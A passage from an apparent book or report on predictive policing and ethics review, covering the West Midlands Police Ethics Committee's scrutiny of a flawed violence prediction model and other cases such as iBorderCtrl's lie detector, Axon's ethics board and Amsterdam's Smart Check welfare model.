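Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the force should randomly discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there before updating the forecast, and only 10% of those found in the other area. This cancels the effect of the extra visits. They warn that the correction might fail unless officers find, and residents report, crime in proportion to how much there is.

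The danger therefore depends on the type of crime. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so records of it depend much more on where officers look. Victims' reports are uneven too. The Markup cites official US figures showing that people reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022.

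### How patrols can hide a correct forecast

A successful patrol has the opposite effect on the records. Suppose a tool marks ten squares that would each have one burglary tonight without patrols, and patrols prevent four of the burglaries. The records show six, so the tool appears to have been right 60% of the time, although every forecast was correct. If the patrols had prevented all ten, the tool's accuracy would appear to be zero.

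In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes when officers did not have its map and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues took the fall as a sign that patrols had prevented crime, although a drop from 46 crimes to 38 could be chance. The analyst's squares contained about 2% of crimes in both cases.

Accuracy figures from a tool in daily use can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether officers mainly find crimes or prevent them. The Plainfield and Kent studies avoided this problem because nobody had acted on the forecasts. Even a silent trial does not remove the feedback completely, because past patrols may have shaped the records the software learned from.

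The problem is harder to avoid with tools that score people. If officers help someone with a high score and that person stays out of trouble, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. If they watch the person closely and make an arrest, the prediction seems to have come true. The 29% figure for Chicago's later list could be too high or too low for these reasons, depending on how its makers counted involvement in gun violence.

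One solution would be to choose at random, from people with similar scores, whom to put on the list. The Chicago police weren't willing to do this. Leaving people at high risk without help is hard to justify if the help works, but nobody had shown that Chicago's help worked. A force with too few officers to visit everyone with a high score has to leave some people out anyway, and choosing them at random would at least show whether the visits prevent violence.

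### What the law now allows

The European Union has banned some predictions about people, however accurate they are. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

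The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". Chicago's staff adjusted their list by hand, and a police force could argue that such adjustments take a system outside the ban. The Act treats many of the remaining tools for assessing people's risk of offending as high-risk and sets requirements for their accuracy and human oversight. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally does not cover forecasts of places.

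*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020 and that two other US cities banned predictive policing, Santa Cruz in 2020 and Oakland in 2021. Geolitica announced in 2023 that it would close. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code that predicted crime.

The AI Act does not apply to police forces in the UK. Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used some form of crime prediction, mostly to predict where crime would happen, and called for a ban. It argued that the tools repeat discrimination because they rely on data from discriminatory policing, such as stop-and-search records. The feedback research supports this argument most strongly for offences that police discover themselves.

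The UK government, by contrast, announced plans in August 2025 for an interactive map of England and Wales that would forecast where crime is likely to happen. The map is due to be ready by 2030. It would combine data from the police, councils and social services, including information about known offenders, so its forecasts about places would be based partly on records about people. PoliceAI, the planned national centre for testing police tools, could compare the map with those that forces already have before any officer uses it on patrol.

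## What happened when an ethics panel judged a predictive policing model?

Between November 2019 and July 2020, the West Midlands panel, then called the Ethics Committee, reviewed a real model much like the invented violence tool. The developers first reported a precision of 54%, then found a coding error that invalidated the figure. They later presented a redesigned model, which the committee unanimously advised the police force to reject. The committee publishes most of its papers and minutes, so outsiders can see what the developers claimed, what members asked and who found the error.

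### The committee's job

The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Terms of Reference* require members to consider whether the data and methods are "sufficiently accurate, appropriate and rigorous" to support reasonable conclusions. The suggested questions cover who collected the data, how old the data are and what is missing. Once a tool is in use, members can also ask whether anyone has measured its effects soundly.

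Police staff present a project, answer questions and leave the room. The members, who are unpaid and usually get the papers a week beforehand, then try to agree on their advice:

- A: approve the project.
- B: approve it with minor amendments.
- C: approve it with major amendments.
- D: reject it.
- E: ask for more information before advising.

A sixth option, F, applies to tools already in use and lets members advise the force to continue or change course. Option E lets them withhold approval without having to show that a project is unsound. They chose E for three of the seven projects they voted on in July 2020.

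### A model with 54% precision

The violence model came from a Home Office project that West Midlands Police led on behalf of several forces and the National Crime Agency, with the consultancy Accenture as a contractor. The team wanted to predict who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within the next 24 months. According to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model would give a risk score to everyone already known to the police.

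The model used information about a person's past, such as earlier offences, times as a victim and mentions in intelligence reports. It also used references to guns and knives that software had found in the text of police records, and measures of how closely the person was linked to people charged with serious violence. The team left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce the risk of bias. The team counted people as offenders only if police had charged them, so the model was predicting charges rather than offending.

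The team trained the model on records from before 2014 and tested it on records from 2015 and 2016. The team reported precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. Testing on later records is good practice, but errors in the code that prepares the data can still make the result unreliable.

Two people had already reviewed parts of the work. One, who worked for the contractor but not on the project, recommended training the model on equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders. The team tried this, but precision fell significantly, which it attributed to having to discard data. The other, a forensic psychologist, looked at whether the predictors matched clinical experience and research. Neither seems to have found the coding error. The team also planned an independent evaluation but had not yet found anyone to do it.

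The National Data Analytics Solution team argued that the model's false positives were justified because nobody can predict crime perfectly. It expected wrong forecasts to have "minimal impact on individual rights". It also wanted forces to start using the model before the team had worked out what officers should do with the results. In support, it cited experimental proportionality, an idea that the committee's chair and vice chair, Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace, had helped propose.

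### What the committee asked in November 2019

Superintendent Nick Dale presented the model to the committee on 27 November 2019. According to the minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2019), members asked whether a tool with 54% precision was fit for purpose. Dale replied that of the roughly 2.4 million people in the data, about 1,300, or 0.05%, would commit a first offence of this kind. He argued that a list on which more than half the names were right would therefore give the police an unprecedented chance to step in early.

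Almost all the panel's members thought 54% precision was very low, and the minutes describe it as "non-significant". The members may have been comparing it with a coin toss, but that comparison would make sense only if half the people in the records were future offenders. With a base rate of 0.05%, 54% would be about a thousand times the precision of picking people at random.

The minutes do not show anyone asking whether 54% was implausibly high. At that rate, a list of 100 names would contain 54 future offenders and only 46 of the other 2.4 million people. A result that good for such a rare event is a reason to look for a mistake in the data or the code before discussing what to do with the list.

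The committee did ask the more useful question of whether the police already knew the people on the list. Dale said the team had not finished reviewing the people it had flagged. Members also wrote that acting on false positives could be very harmful.

Recall got less attention. If the figure of 1,300 offenders covered both forces, each force received a list of 100 names, and the claimed precision was right, the lists would have contained 54 + 74 = 128 future offenders, or about 10% of the total. Dale accepted that the model would miss people but expected it to find some the force did not know about.

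The committee voted unanimously for option E. It could not have advised the force to go ahead in any case, because it had not seen legal advice on the model or a data protection assessment specific to it. Members asked for more analysis of the model's errors, reasons for choosing each predictor, and evidence that the model improved on existing ways of choosing whom to help. They also wanted limits on what officers could do with the scores, and an independent review involving a data scientist.

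### Who found the error

In a March 2020 update to the committee, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) team reported that, while preparing the model for live use, it had found a coding error in how it had defined the training data. It did not say that the committee's questions had played any part. With the data it had, the team now thought it could not identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision".

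The update did not explain how the error had inflated the results. The error may have caused data leakage, in which a model gets information it would not have in real use. The team said the investment had still been worthwhile because it had produced tools for combining and analysing data from different forces. The team had already begun looking for a different type of violence to predict.

West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a table of members' comments and official replies, shows that some members thought this was too hasty. One wanted the team to work out why the model had failed before trying other targets, and suggested that police records might not contain the information needed to predict violence. Another called the error a "stark reminder" that a bad model could lead to coercive action against people for no good reason, but praised the team for finding it. The committee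 chose option E again.

The same exchange shows how easily both sides could misunderstand the figures. The team had built a model to find cases of modern slavery in a separate project. One panel member took a figure of about 60% to mean that the model correctly identified 60 of every 100 cases reviewed. The team replied that the 60.6% was recall, but then said the model missed 17.02% of cases. A model that finds 60.6% of cases misses 39.4% of them, so the 17% must have been a share of something else.

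The committee asked the team to use plain counts in future: how many people were in the data, how many the model would pick out, how many of those it would pick out wrongly, and how many cases it would miss. Readers can check whether these numbers add up, which makes mistakes harder to hide. The committee advised approving the slavery model with minor amendments.

### An easier target

By July 2020 the developers had redesigned the violence model. In a new submission, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) team said the original model's true precision was significantly lower than 54% or 74%. The team had compared five versions, relaxing different parts of the original target. The version with the highest precision no longer required that the offence be the person's first, that it involve a weapon, or that the weapon be a gun or knife.

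Oswald later put the best version's precision at 38%, while press reports put it as high as 51% for West Yorkshire. Both figures could be right if Oswald's covered only the West Midlands.

The new target was much more common. The team now gave a base rate of 1.9% among about 400,000 people, compared with the 0.05% it had quoted in November for first offences with a gun or knife among 2.4 million people. The rates cover different events and populations, so the difference does not mean that violence had become more common.

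As with the invented violence tool, a higher base rate raises precision even if the model gets no better at telling future offenders from other people. Suppose a model finds 30% of future offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Its precision is about 1.5% with a base rate of 0.05%, and about 37% with a base rate of 1.9%.

The easier target was also less useful. The original aim was to reach people before they first used a gun or knife, but the new model could flag people who had already committed serious violence. The team acknowledged that the police would already have had a lot of contact with many of the highest-scoring people, and would often have tried to prevent further violence. Dale told the committee that the broader group was less focused and so potentially less useful.

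### Did the model improve on the police's own list?

The National Data Analytics Solution team responded by combining the model with lists that forces already made. West Midlands Police's Project Guardian chose people for help or other action to prevent knife crime. In a test on past records, the Guardian method picked 65 people, and the model rated 29 of them as at elevated risk. The team reported results for all 65 and for the 29, so subtraction gives the results for the other 36.

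| | People | Went on to commit serious violence | Did so with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Guardian list and picked by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| On the Guardian list but not picked by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |
| Whole Guardian list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |

The team compared the 45% with the 37% for the whole list, which includes the 29 people the model picked. The fairer comparison is with the 36 people it did not pick, 31% of whom went on to commit serious violence, a gap of about 14 percentage points.

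Chance could easily produce a gap of this size in groups this small. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance from one sample to another, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 29 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 points. The usual 95% range is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here runs from roughly −9 to +38 points. The model might have been very good at identifying the most dangerous people on the list, or slightly worse than picking names at random. If the true gap were 14 points, the team would have needed about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The figures for knives look more impressive, but they rest on eight people.

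If the gap was real and the force could help only 29 of the 65 people, choosing at random would include, on average, about 11 who went on to commit serious violence. Choosing with the model would include 13 and miss the other 11. That might be a reasonable way to ration scarce help, but it is a modest gain for a system that scores hundreds of thousands of people.

The Guardian list alone had a precision of 37%, about the same as Oswald's best figure for the model alone. The model might still have been useful if it found different people. Only three of its 100 highest scorers were on the Guardian list, but the team did not establish whether the other 97 were new to the police or already well known to them.

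The test also could not show whether help from the police would prevent any violence. The team had reconstructed Guardian's method and applied it to one set of past records. It warned that the results were preliminary and might differ next time, and it promised more tests before using the model.

Under the submission's proposed safeguards, officers would have to review each of the 100 highest scorers and justify any action with more than the score. The model would also pick out a larger group at elevated risk, perhaps 2,000 people, with a precision of at least 30%, so as many as 1,400 of them would not go on to commit serious violence in the next two years. The police would act on the elevated-risk rating only if the person was also on another list.

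### Why the committee voted to reject it

At the meeting on 1 July 2020, a member asked why the team thought the model's precision was high enough. Dale said the team judged this by comparing the model with the force's own choices. One member thought combining the lists made sense because predictions about individuals were so inaccurate. Another complained that the committee kept raising the same concerns while the project went ahead regardless, and several members agreed.

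The minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) record a unanimous vote for option D, which advised the force to discontinue the project. The committee said it had too little information about how the model would improve decisions or why the team thought its accuracy was good enough. It also wanted detailed plans for protecting young people from unjust or coercive treatment. The committee voted this way because members had raised these concerns more than once without getting clear answers.

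Oswald later wrote that the committee had based its advice mainly on the model's lack of statistical validity, as well as on the missing safeguards. According to the minutes, members said the developers had failed to show that the model was good enough, but did not find it invalid. This is a reasonable way to decide, because the developers had the data and the committee did not. The comparison with the Guardian list was too small to settle the question.

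The committee rejected a model that its developers said was not ready. The developers had asked for comments on their approach and planned more tests before using the model. The vote therefore gave the force a reason to stop spending money on the model, but it did not stop a tool that was about to go live.

At the same meeting, the force's analysts said they had dropped their plan to predict violence from reports of community tension because the number of reports had stayed fairly stable while violence rose. A member asked whether the reports were now too unreliable to use in other models, and an analyst replied that the reports themselves were not a particular concern. The committee had no decision to make but praised the analysts for being willing to drop the project.

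In both projects, people with access to the data and code found the technical problem. A committee that meets every few months and reads summaries is unlikely to catch a coding error. But it can ask whether a working model would be worth using, and make it easier for analysts to admit when a model does not work.

### Forecasts that went ahead

The committee's questions had a different result for two tools that forecast where violence would happen over the next four weeks, one for stabbings and one for serious violence in general. In July 2020 a member asked whether the stabbing forecasts would tell officers anything new, since the hotspots had been in and around city centres for about 20 years. The analyst said the forecasts would be useful for identifying less obvious places.

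The committee first asked for more information about both tools, then advised approval with major amendments. By November 2021 it had advised proceeding with both, subject to minor amendments. It also asked the force to test the stabbing forecasts in live use. Intelligence staff then used the tools for several months to recommend where to send a taskforce of 26 officers. West Midlands Police's *Evaluation of the predictive tools for short term forecasting of Knife Crime* (2023), written by the force's own analysts, reported the results.

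The stabbing forecasts had a precision of 36%, so a little over a third of the squares they marked had a stabbing in the next four weeks. Their recall was 17%, so they missed about five in six of the squares where stabbings occurred. Compared with the traditional method of marking past hotspots, the forecasts had about 47% higher precision, which implies that the hotspot method's precision was around 25%, but much lower recall.

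The analysts preferred the new forecasts because they sent officers to fewer places where nothing happened. That preference may be sensible for a taskforce that can cover only a few places at once. But a fairer test would have had each method mark the same number of squares, as in the trials in Kent and Los Angeles.

The analysts also reported that the model's error in predicting the number of stabbings was 18% lower than the hotspot method's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most squares have no stabbings in any four weeks, so a forecast can reduce its average error by predicting very few stabbings.

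The evaluation has less evidence on whether the forecasts reduced violence. It reports that the force moved the taskforce from west Birmingham to Walsall in December 2022, partly because the tool predicted that violence in west Birmingham would stay under control. West Birmingham then had a murder and six knife incidents, and the taskforce went back for two days. This one case does not show whether the forecasts worked.

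In 2020 a committee member worried that the police might offer a little youth work alongside a lot of stop and search. According to the evaluation, over four weeks in late 2022 the taskforce carried out 72 stops and searches, made 27 arrests, recovered 15 weapons and made 12 referrals to support services. The committee could now see what officers were doing, but not what they would have done without the forecasts. By then, the force no longer regularly used the tool for serious violence in general. It had shifted its priority to stabbings of young people and was running a randomised trial of visible patrols in hotspots.

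### What the 2024 study found

Oswald and colleagues studied the committee's influence over six months. They interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six police officers or analysts, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the committee's papers and watched demonstrations of two tools.

Most interviewees thought the scrutiny was worthwhile. One police representative could not think of any recommendation they had ignored. Another said the force had shelved the violence model partly because the committee kept objecting that 54% was not good enough. The study describes the coding error as coming to light later. The developers reported it after the committee first raised doubts, but four months before the vote to reject the model. The committee therefore deserves some credit for stopping the project, but not for finding the error.

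The clearest example of the committee's influence concerned a model that forecast which offenders would move on to more harmful crimes within two years. Because of the committee's concerns, the force removed records of stops and searches that had found nothing from the model's data. A police representative said that removing data because of possible bias had not made the model less accurate.

The committee seems to have missed a problem with the same model's precision. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 found it 92% accurate, with 75% recall but only 38% precision. Those figures imply that about 5% of the offenders went on to more harmful crimes, so a tool that flagged nobody would have been about 95% accurate. Precision had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no sign in the minutes that members commented on it when they received the evaluation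 in November 2022.

The committee had rejected the violence model when its precision was, by Oswald's account, no better than this. The cases differ, because officers were already supervising many of the people the second model scored, and an early version of a rebuilt model was more precise. The minutes are also brief and may omit some of the discussion. But members may not notice that a tool has got worse even when the force gives them the figures. The committee was more concerned about a proposal to add records of people whom the police suspected but had not charged, which it was still discussing with the force in 2024.

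The study also found that the committee still had trouble finding out what happened to tools after it had reviewed them, and that members without technical training relied on those who had it. Some police interviewees thought the committee was interfering in decisions that belonged to the chief constable. One complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, although the committee had no power to give or refuse it. So an advisory panel may in practice be able to delay a tool, at least while the force takes its advice seriously.

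Oswald and another of the researchers sat on the committee. To limit bias, colleagues with no direct link to the committee chose which members and analysts to interview, and analysed what they said. Much of the evidence still comes from people describing their own influence. Only one of the two tools the researchers saw was fully in use, so they could not judge whether the committee's advice generally led to better policing.

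### The stalking model and Copilot

The panel still asks about errors, and its doubts about the stalking and harassment model in 2024/25 were similar to those it had about the violence model in 2019.

The force's best-known AI failure since then involved a general-purpose assistant rather than a risk score. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, partly on the basis of police intelligence. The police report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he said it had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired later that month.

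Precision and recall on past cases would have been little help here, because staff can ask an assistant like Copilot almost anything and no test can cover every question. A false answer can also look just like a true one. A panel reviewing such a tool needs to know how staff will check its answers before putting them in a report, and who will notice if they don't.

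## Can ethical approval make an invalid tool look legitimate?

In November 2019 the developers of the West Midlands violence model wanted police forces to start using it, although nobody independent had tested it. One reason they gave the ethics committee was that "an appropriate existing system of oversight, challenge, and review" was already in place. The committee was part of that system and had not yet given its advice. Developers can therefore use a panel's existence to support a tool before the panel has decided anything.

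### How approval turns into credit

People may think an approval covers more than the panel examined. Suppose the panel reviewing the invented violence tool looks only at privacy and how officers will behave on their visits, and is satisfied with both. The force then announces that an independent ethics panel has approved the tool. The announcement is true, but most residents would assume somebody had checked whether the scores were right.

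Developers and panels can also make each other seem more credible. A panel usually has only the accuracy figures the developer supplies. If the panel accepts them and the developer then tells buyers that an ethics panel has reviewed the tool's accuracy, the accuracy claim seems to have two independent sources, though both rely on the same figures.

A panel that repeatedly asks for improvements can also make an invalid tool look legitimate, because it treats the tool's purpose as settled. The panel might ask for better data, then clearer guidance for officers, then an appeals process. The developer can meet each request and build up a record of solved problems even if nobody has asked whether the outcome can be predicted at all. Oswald notes that the West Midlands committee's terms of reference call for pragmatic advice from members on "how to move forward". That wording encourages members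 to discuss conditions, although they can also vote to reject a project.

Approval may be most misleading when a panel judges validity but does so badly. In the invented figures below, half the tools submitted to a panel work.

| Panel | Share of working tools it approves | Share of useless tools it approves | Chance that an approved tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges validity well | 90% | 20% | 82% |
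| Judges validity badly | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Ignores validity | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Someone who is 50% confident that a tool is valid will become 82% confident if it is approved by a panel they believe judges validity well. If the panel actually judges validity badly, that is 29 points too high. If the panel ignores validity and says so, their confidence stays at 50%. But if it ignores validity without saying so, they may still become 82% confident, which is 32 points too high. Ignoring validity is therefore safer than judging it badly only if people know that the panel ignores it.

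### The appeal to oversight in the West Midlands

The National Data Analytics Solution team cited existing oversight when it had to explain why the model's intrusion on privacy was necessary and proportionate. It said that the project was part of a Home Office programme, that the Police and Crime Commissioner's office oversaw the money, and that a governance group including the ethics committee's chair supervised the work. It also said it was in contact with two national bodies about guidance on police data analysis. It did not claim that any of these bodies had tested the model.

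Because the chair also sat on the governance group, the committee may have heard about problems early. The arrangement also let the developers count the same person's scrutiny twice, once in the group and once in the committee.

The team did nothing improper by mentioning oversight, since experimental proportionality, which it also cited, depends on oversight. But oversight is a reason to use an unproven tool only if the overseers can find out that the tool is failing. Oswald wrote in 2022 that the committee could review only what the force gave it and could not start an investigation. The committee also relied on the force to explain how the analysis would help with the policing problem.

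In the same article, Oswald wrote that the committee had given the force "productive challenge" and "a certain level of validation for the projects that have progressed". "Validation" here probably means endorsement, not statistical testing, but a force could quote the phrase without explaining the difference.

Oswald also considered the charge of "ethics theatre", the columnist John Naughton's phrase for boards that technology companies set up to oversee themselves. Oswald accepted that the committee was a form of self-regulation and could arguably face similar criticism, but replied that it considered scientific validity and legal proportionality as well as ethical principles. Oswald added that it would need constant attention to avoid undue deference to the police.

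The committee's decision on the violence model supports Oswald's reply, because it voted to reject the model even though the developers cited oversight. The risk of undeserved legitimacy is greater for projects the committee approved without seeing how they performed in live use.

### A lie detector for the border

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project meant to speed up checks on travellers entering by land. Before their journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard over a webcam. Software would look for signs of lying in tiny movements of their faces, and a human guard would later see a risk score based partly on the result.

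*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes how the developers tested the lie detector on 32 people who played truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones received false identities and packed a suitcase that included a banned item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The software was correct about 74% of the time when people were lying and 76% of the time when they were telling the truth. All 86,586 pieces of data that the developers extracted from the videos came from these 32 people. Of the 32, 22 were men and 22 were white Europeans, although the system was for travellers from outside the EU.

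Even if the software did as well at a real border, most of the people it flagged would be honest. Suppose 100,000 travellers use it and 1,000 of them lie. It would catch about 740 liars and wrongly flag about 24,000 truthful travellers, so only about 3% of those flagged would be lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik use the same kind of reasoning to argue that the system was very unlikely to work for mass screening.

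Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions*, raise two more doubts. Psychologists disagree about whether these facial movements reveal lies at all. In a separate study, trained parole officers spotted lies about 77% of the time, so the software might add nothing to what trained staff can do. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different tests.

The project had ethical review. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a summary of a lawsuit over the project's documents, lists a first report by an ethics adviser, a report on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, and a legal and ethical review covering the whole EU. In *iBorderCtrl*, AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates and campaigns on automated systems, gives some of the section headings, including the definition of false positives and negatives, the ethical implications of false positives,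 and automated decision-making.

So the reviewers did consider what would happen to people the software wrongly flagged. The public does not know whether the reviewers also asked how often that would happen or whether a face can show that someone is lying, because the EU's research funding agency blacked out nearly all of the report on profiling and stigmatisation.

### What officials said about the reviews

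The European Commission still used the reviews to defend the project. Patrick Breyer, the member of the European Parliament who brought the lawsuit, reports in *iBorderCtrl* that the Commission referred critics to an independent ethics evaluation that it refused to release. In 2019 the Commission also said that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed the scientific assumptions. But according to Breyer, the funding agency admitted in court that it had not checked whether the project's subject and methods were scientifically sound.

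Both statements could be true if outside experts had looked at the science and the agency had simply accepted their view. Breyer is a party to the dispute and chose which remarks to quote. But without the evaluations, nobody else can tell how closely anyone examined the evidence.

In the European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, the Commissioner said that the trials had involved only the project's own staff and that nobody had planned to deploy a working system. Trials on staff can't show how often the software would flag ordinary travellers. Breyer says the Commission also admitted that the project had never measured its error rate, but in the written answer the Commissioner said only that detailed results were not yet available.

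A project report obtained by AlgorithmWatch describes a goal of moving beyond research to "real products on the market". Another EU project, TRESSPASS, built on the project's results, and Breyer says the Manchester scientists behind the lie detector patented it and sell it through a company. An ethical review of a research project can therefore lend credibility to later products that the reviewers may never have considered.

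### The court fight over the ethics reports

Breyer asked for the project's documents in November 2018. The agency refused to release the ethical reports because they assessed the project's developing tools and methods, which it treated as commercially confidential. Breyer sued in March 2019, arguing that the ethical risks of a technology are not a trade secret, and that the university he believed had written the ethics adviser's report had no business interests to protect.

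The General Court ruled partly in Patrick Breyer's favour in December 2021. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the agency could no longer withhold general discussion of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection. It could still keep secret the assessment of iBorderCtrl, the lie detector that the EU had paid for, including the risk of false positives.

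Breyer appealed, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. But the judges corrected one part of the earlier ruling, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt. The General Court had relied on the project members' obligation to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that such an obligation does not create a presumption that they did so. By the same reasoning, a rule that a project must undergo ethical review is not evidence that the reviewers found it sound.

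EU ethics checks on border research may rarely consider validity. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* reports that reviewers rejected only one border security proposal on ethical grounds across two EU research programmes, because of its possible military uses. Many of the projects AlgorithmWatch studied considered few ethical issues beyond data protection and research integrity. The single rejection does not prove that the reviewers were lax, since they could have demanded changes to other proposals. But people can easily mistake a review that mainly covers data protection for a wider approval.

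The Commission could point to the reviews when answering its critics, but this did not satisfy them. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept (2019) that he feared the system might discriminate by ethnic origin, and asked who decided what counted as a sign of lying. No country is known to have put the lie detector into regular use.

### Axon's ethics board

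The ethics board at Axon, the US company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, was much more open about its disagreements. Axon set it up in 2018 with outside experts in fields such as law, policing and computing. In its first report in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, mainly because the technology was not reliable enough to justify that use. Axon agreed not to sell it.

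In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Members voted eight to four against it. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. They said they had urged the company to hold back and that the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings. Axon paused the project.

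The members resigned publicly, so Axon could not suggest that its ethics board supported the drones. But members can resign only once, and a company can replace them. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

The board's advice on face recognition was also limited, because an objection based on poor accuracy loses force as the technology improves. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. A panel that also objects to constant identification of passers-by needs to say so separately, or better accuracy will seem to resolve all its concerns.

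### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. The city did far more checking than most before using the model on real applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025.

Amsterdam chose a model whose workings people could inspect, and left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. It consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. When the tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers adjusted the training data until the gap shrank. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the whole idea.

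In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. Bias reappeared in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and Amsterdam dropped it.

A panel that judged Smart Check on the tests before the pilot would have had good reason to approve it, because the model was transparent and its bias appeared to have been corrected. The pilot showed that those tests did not reliably predict how the model would perform in live use. If the city had stopped at its extensive ethical checks, they could have given Smart Check undeserved credibility. That credibility did not last because the city went on to compare the model with its caseworkers and was willing to act on the result.

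The pilot subjected real applicants to investigations because of a model that didn't work well. A silent trial could have revealed part of the problem without affecting any applicants, but the city would still have had to investigate some flagged applications to learn whether the model was right.

### Does approval make people trust a tool?

No study seems to have measured whether approval by an ethics panel makes people trust an AI tool more. The closest evidence concerns certification labels. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that such labels increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. An ethics panel's approval might have a similar effect. But the survey respondents were choosing whether to use a system, a choice that people on a police list don't have.

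Minkin and Brandner know of no empirical study of trust in automated lie detection at borders, but they cite research suggesting that people often trust things they find too complex to understand. If so, ethical approval may matter most to people who can't check the tool themselves.

Researchers could test this by describing the same tool to three groups of people. They would tell the first group that a panel had checked the tool's accuracy, the second that a panel had checked only its privacy arrangements, and the third that no panel had reviewed it. If the first two groups trusted the tool equally, and more than the third did, the second group would be treating the privacy review as if it had checked accuracy.

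But the public may not be the most important audience. The violence model's developers were addressing a committee and, through it, a chief constable, and the Commission was answering Parliament. Some police staff in the West Midlands treated a panel's advice as permission, and staff who do that may also treat a favourable opinion as proof that a tool is ready.

### What a panel can do

The votes in the West Midlands and at Axon show that advisory bodies sometimes say no, even to the organisation that set them up. A panel that never refuses gives people little reason to trust its approvals, as the table of invented panels shows. But a panel should not refuse good tools just to prove its independence, because people then lose the benefits of those tools.

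Panels can also state publicly what they did not examine. For the invented violence tool, the advice might read: "We considered privacy and the conduct of visits. We did not check the force's estimate that one in five people flagged will commit serious violence." This takes very little work and helps prevent people from misreading a narrow approval. The developer might still quote only the first sentence, so the panel has to publish its advice itself. Outsiders know that the violence model's developers appealed to oversight only because the West Midlands committee published the developers' briefing. The iBorderCtrl reviewers may have written equally careful warnings, but the public can't read them.

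To stop an old approval from covering a tool that has changed, the approval could apply to one version of the software, one cutoff and one use, and expire after a year or when any of these changes. But a busy panel might renew an approval without looking at new results, and the developer could then say that the panel had approved the tool twice. Renewal should therefore depend on results from use, and the panel should say in advance which results would make it withdraw its support.

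An advisory panel can't force anyone to switch off a tool when its approval expires. But it can publish that the approval has lapsed, and a chief constable who kept using the tool would then have to do so without the panel's endorsement.

### Should critics sit on these panels?

Some critics think it is safest to stay off ethics panels. A company or police force chooses the members, sets the questions and controls the information. A well-known sceptic on the panel makes it look more independent, whatever the sceptic says in meetings. Members also get to know the people who present the projects, and may come to see their own job as helping the projects succeed. If the panel has no power, critics may spend time on it and lose some credibility while gaining little influence.

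Refusing to join a panel also has drawbacks. The organisation can usually find other people to sit on it, so a critic's absence may make the panel friendlier. Axon's board might have given weaker advice on face recognition if it had included only the company's supporters. In the West Midlands, panel members obtained test results that the developers might never have published otherwise, and their doubts contributed to the end of the violence model.

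Critics outside a panel can also challenge a tool. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik's analysis of the lie detector, based on public documents, is far more useful to the public than ethics reports that people can't read. Breyer's lawsuit forced the agency to release many documents, though with large parts blacked out. But outsiders usually get involved late and see little of the evidence. These critics had no access to the results of the lie detector's field trials, which a panel could have demanded before supporting further work.

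Joining the panel therefore makes sense when members can see the test results, publish their advice and any dissent, and explain their reasons if they leave. If the organisation refuses these terms, a critic who joins would mostly improve its reputation. The position of Amsterdam's welfare recipients was between the two. They formally advised against Smart Check and the city went ahead with the pilot, but their opposition was on record when the model failed.

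## What must reviewers know, and who else could check validity?

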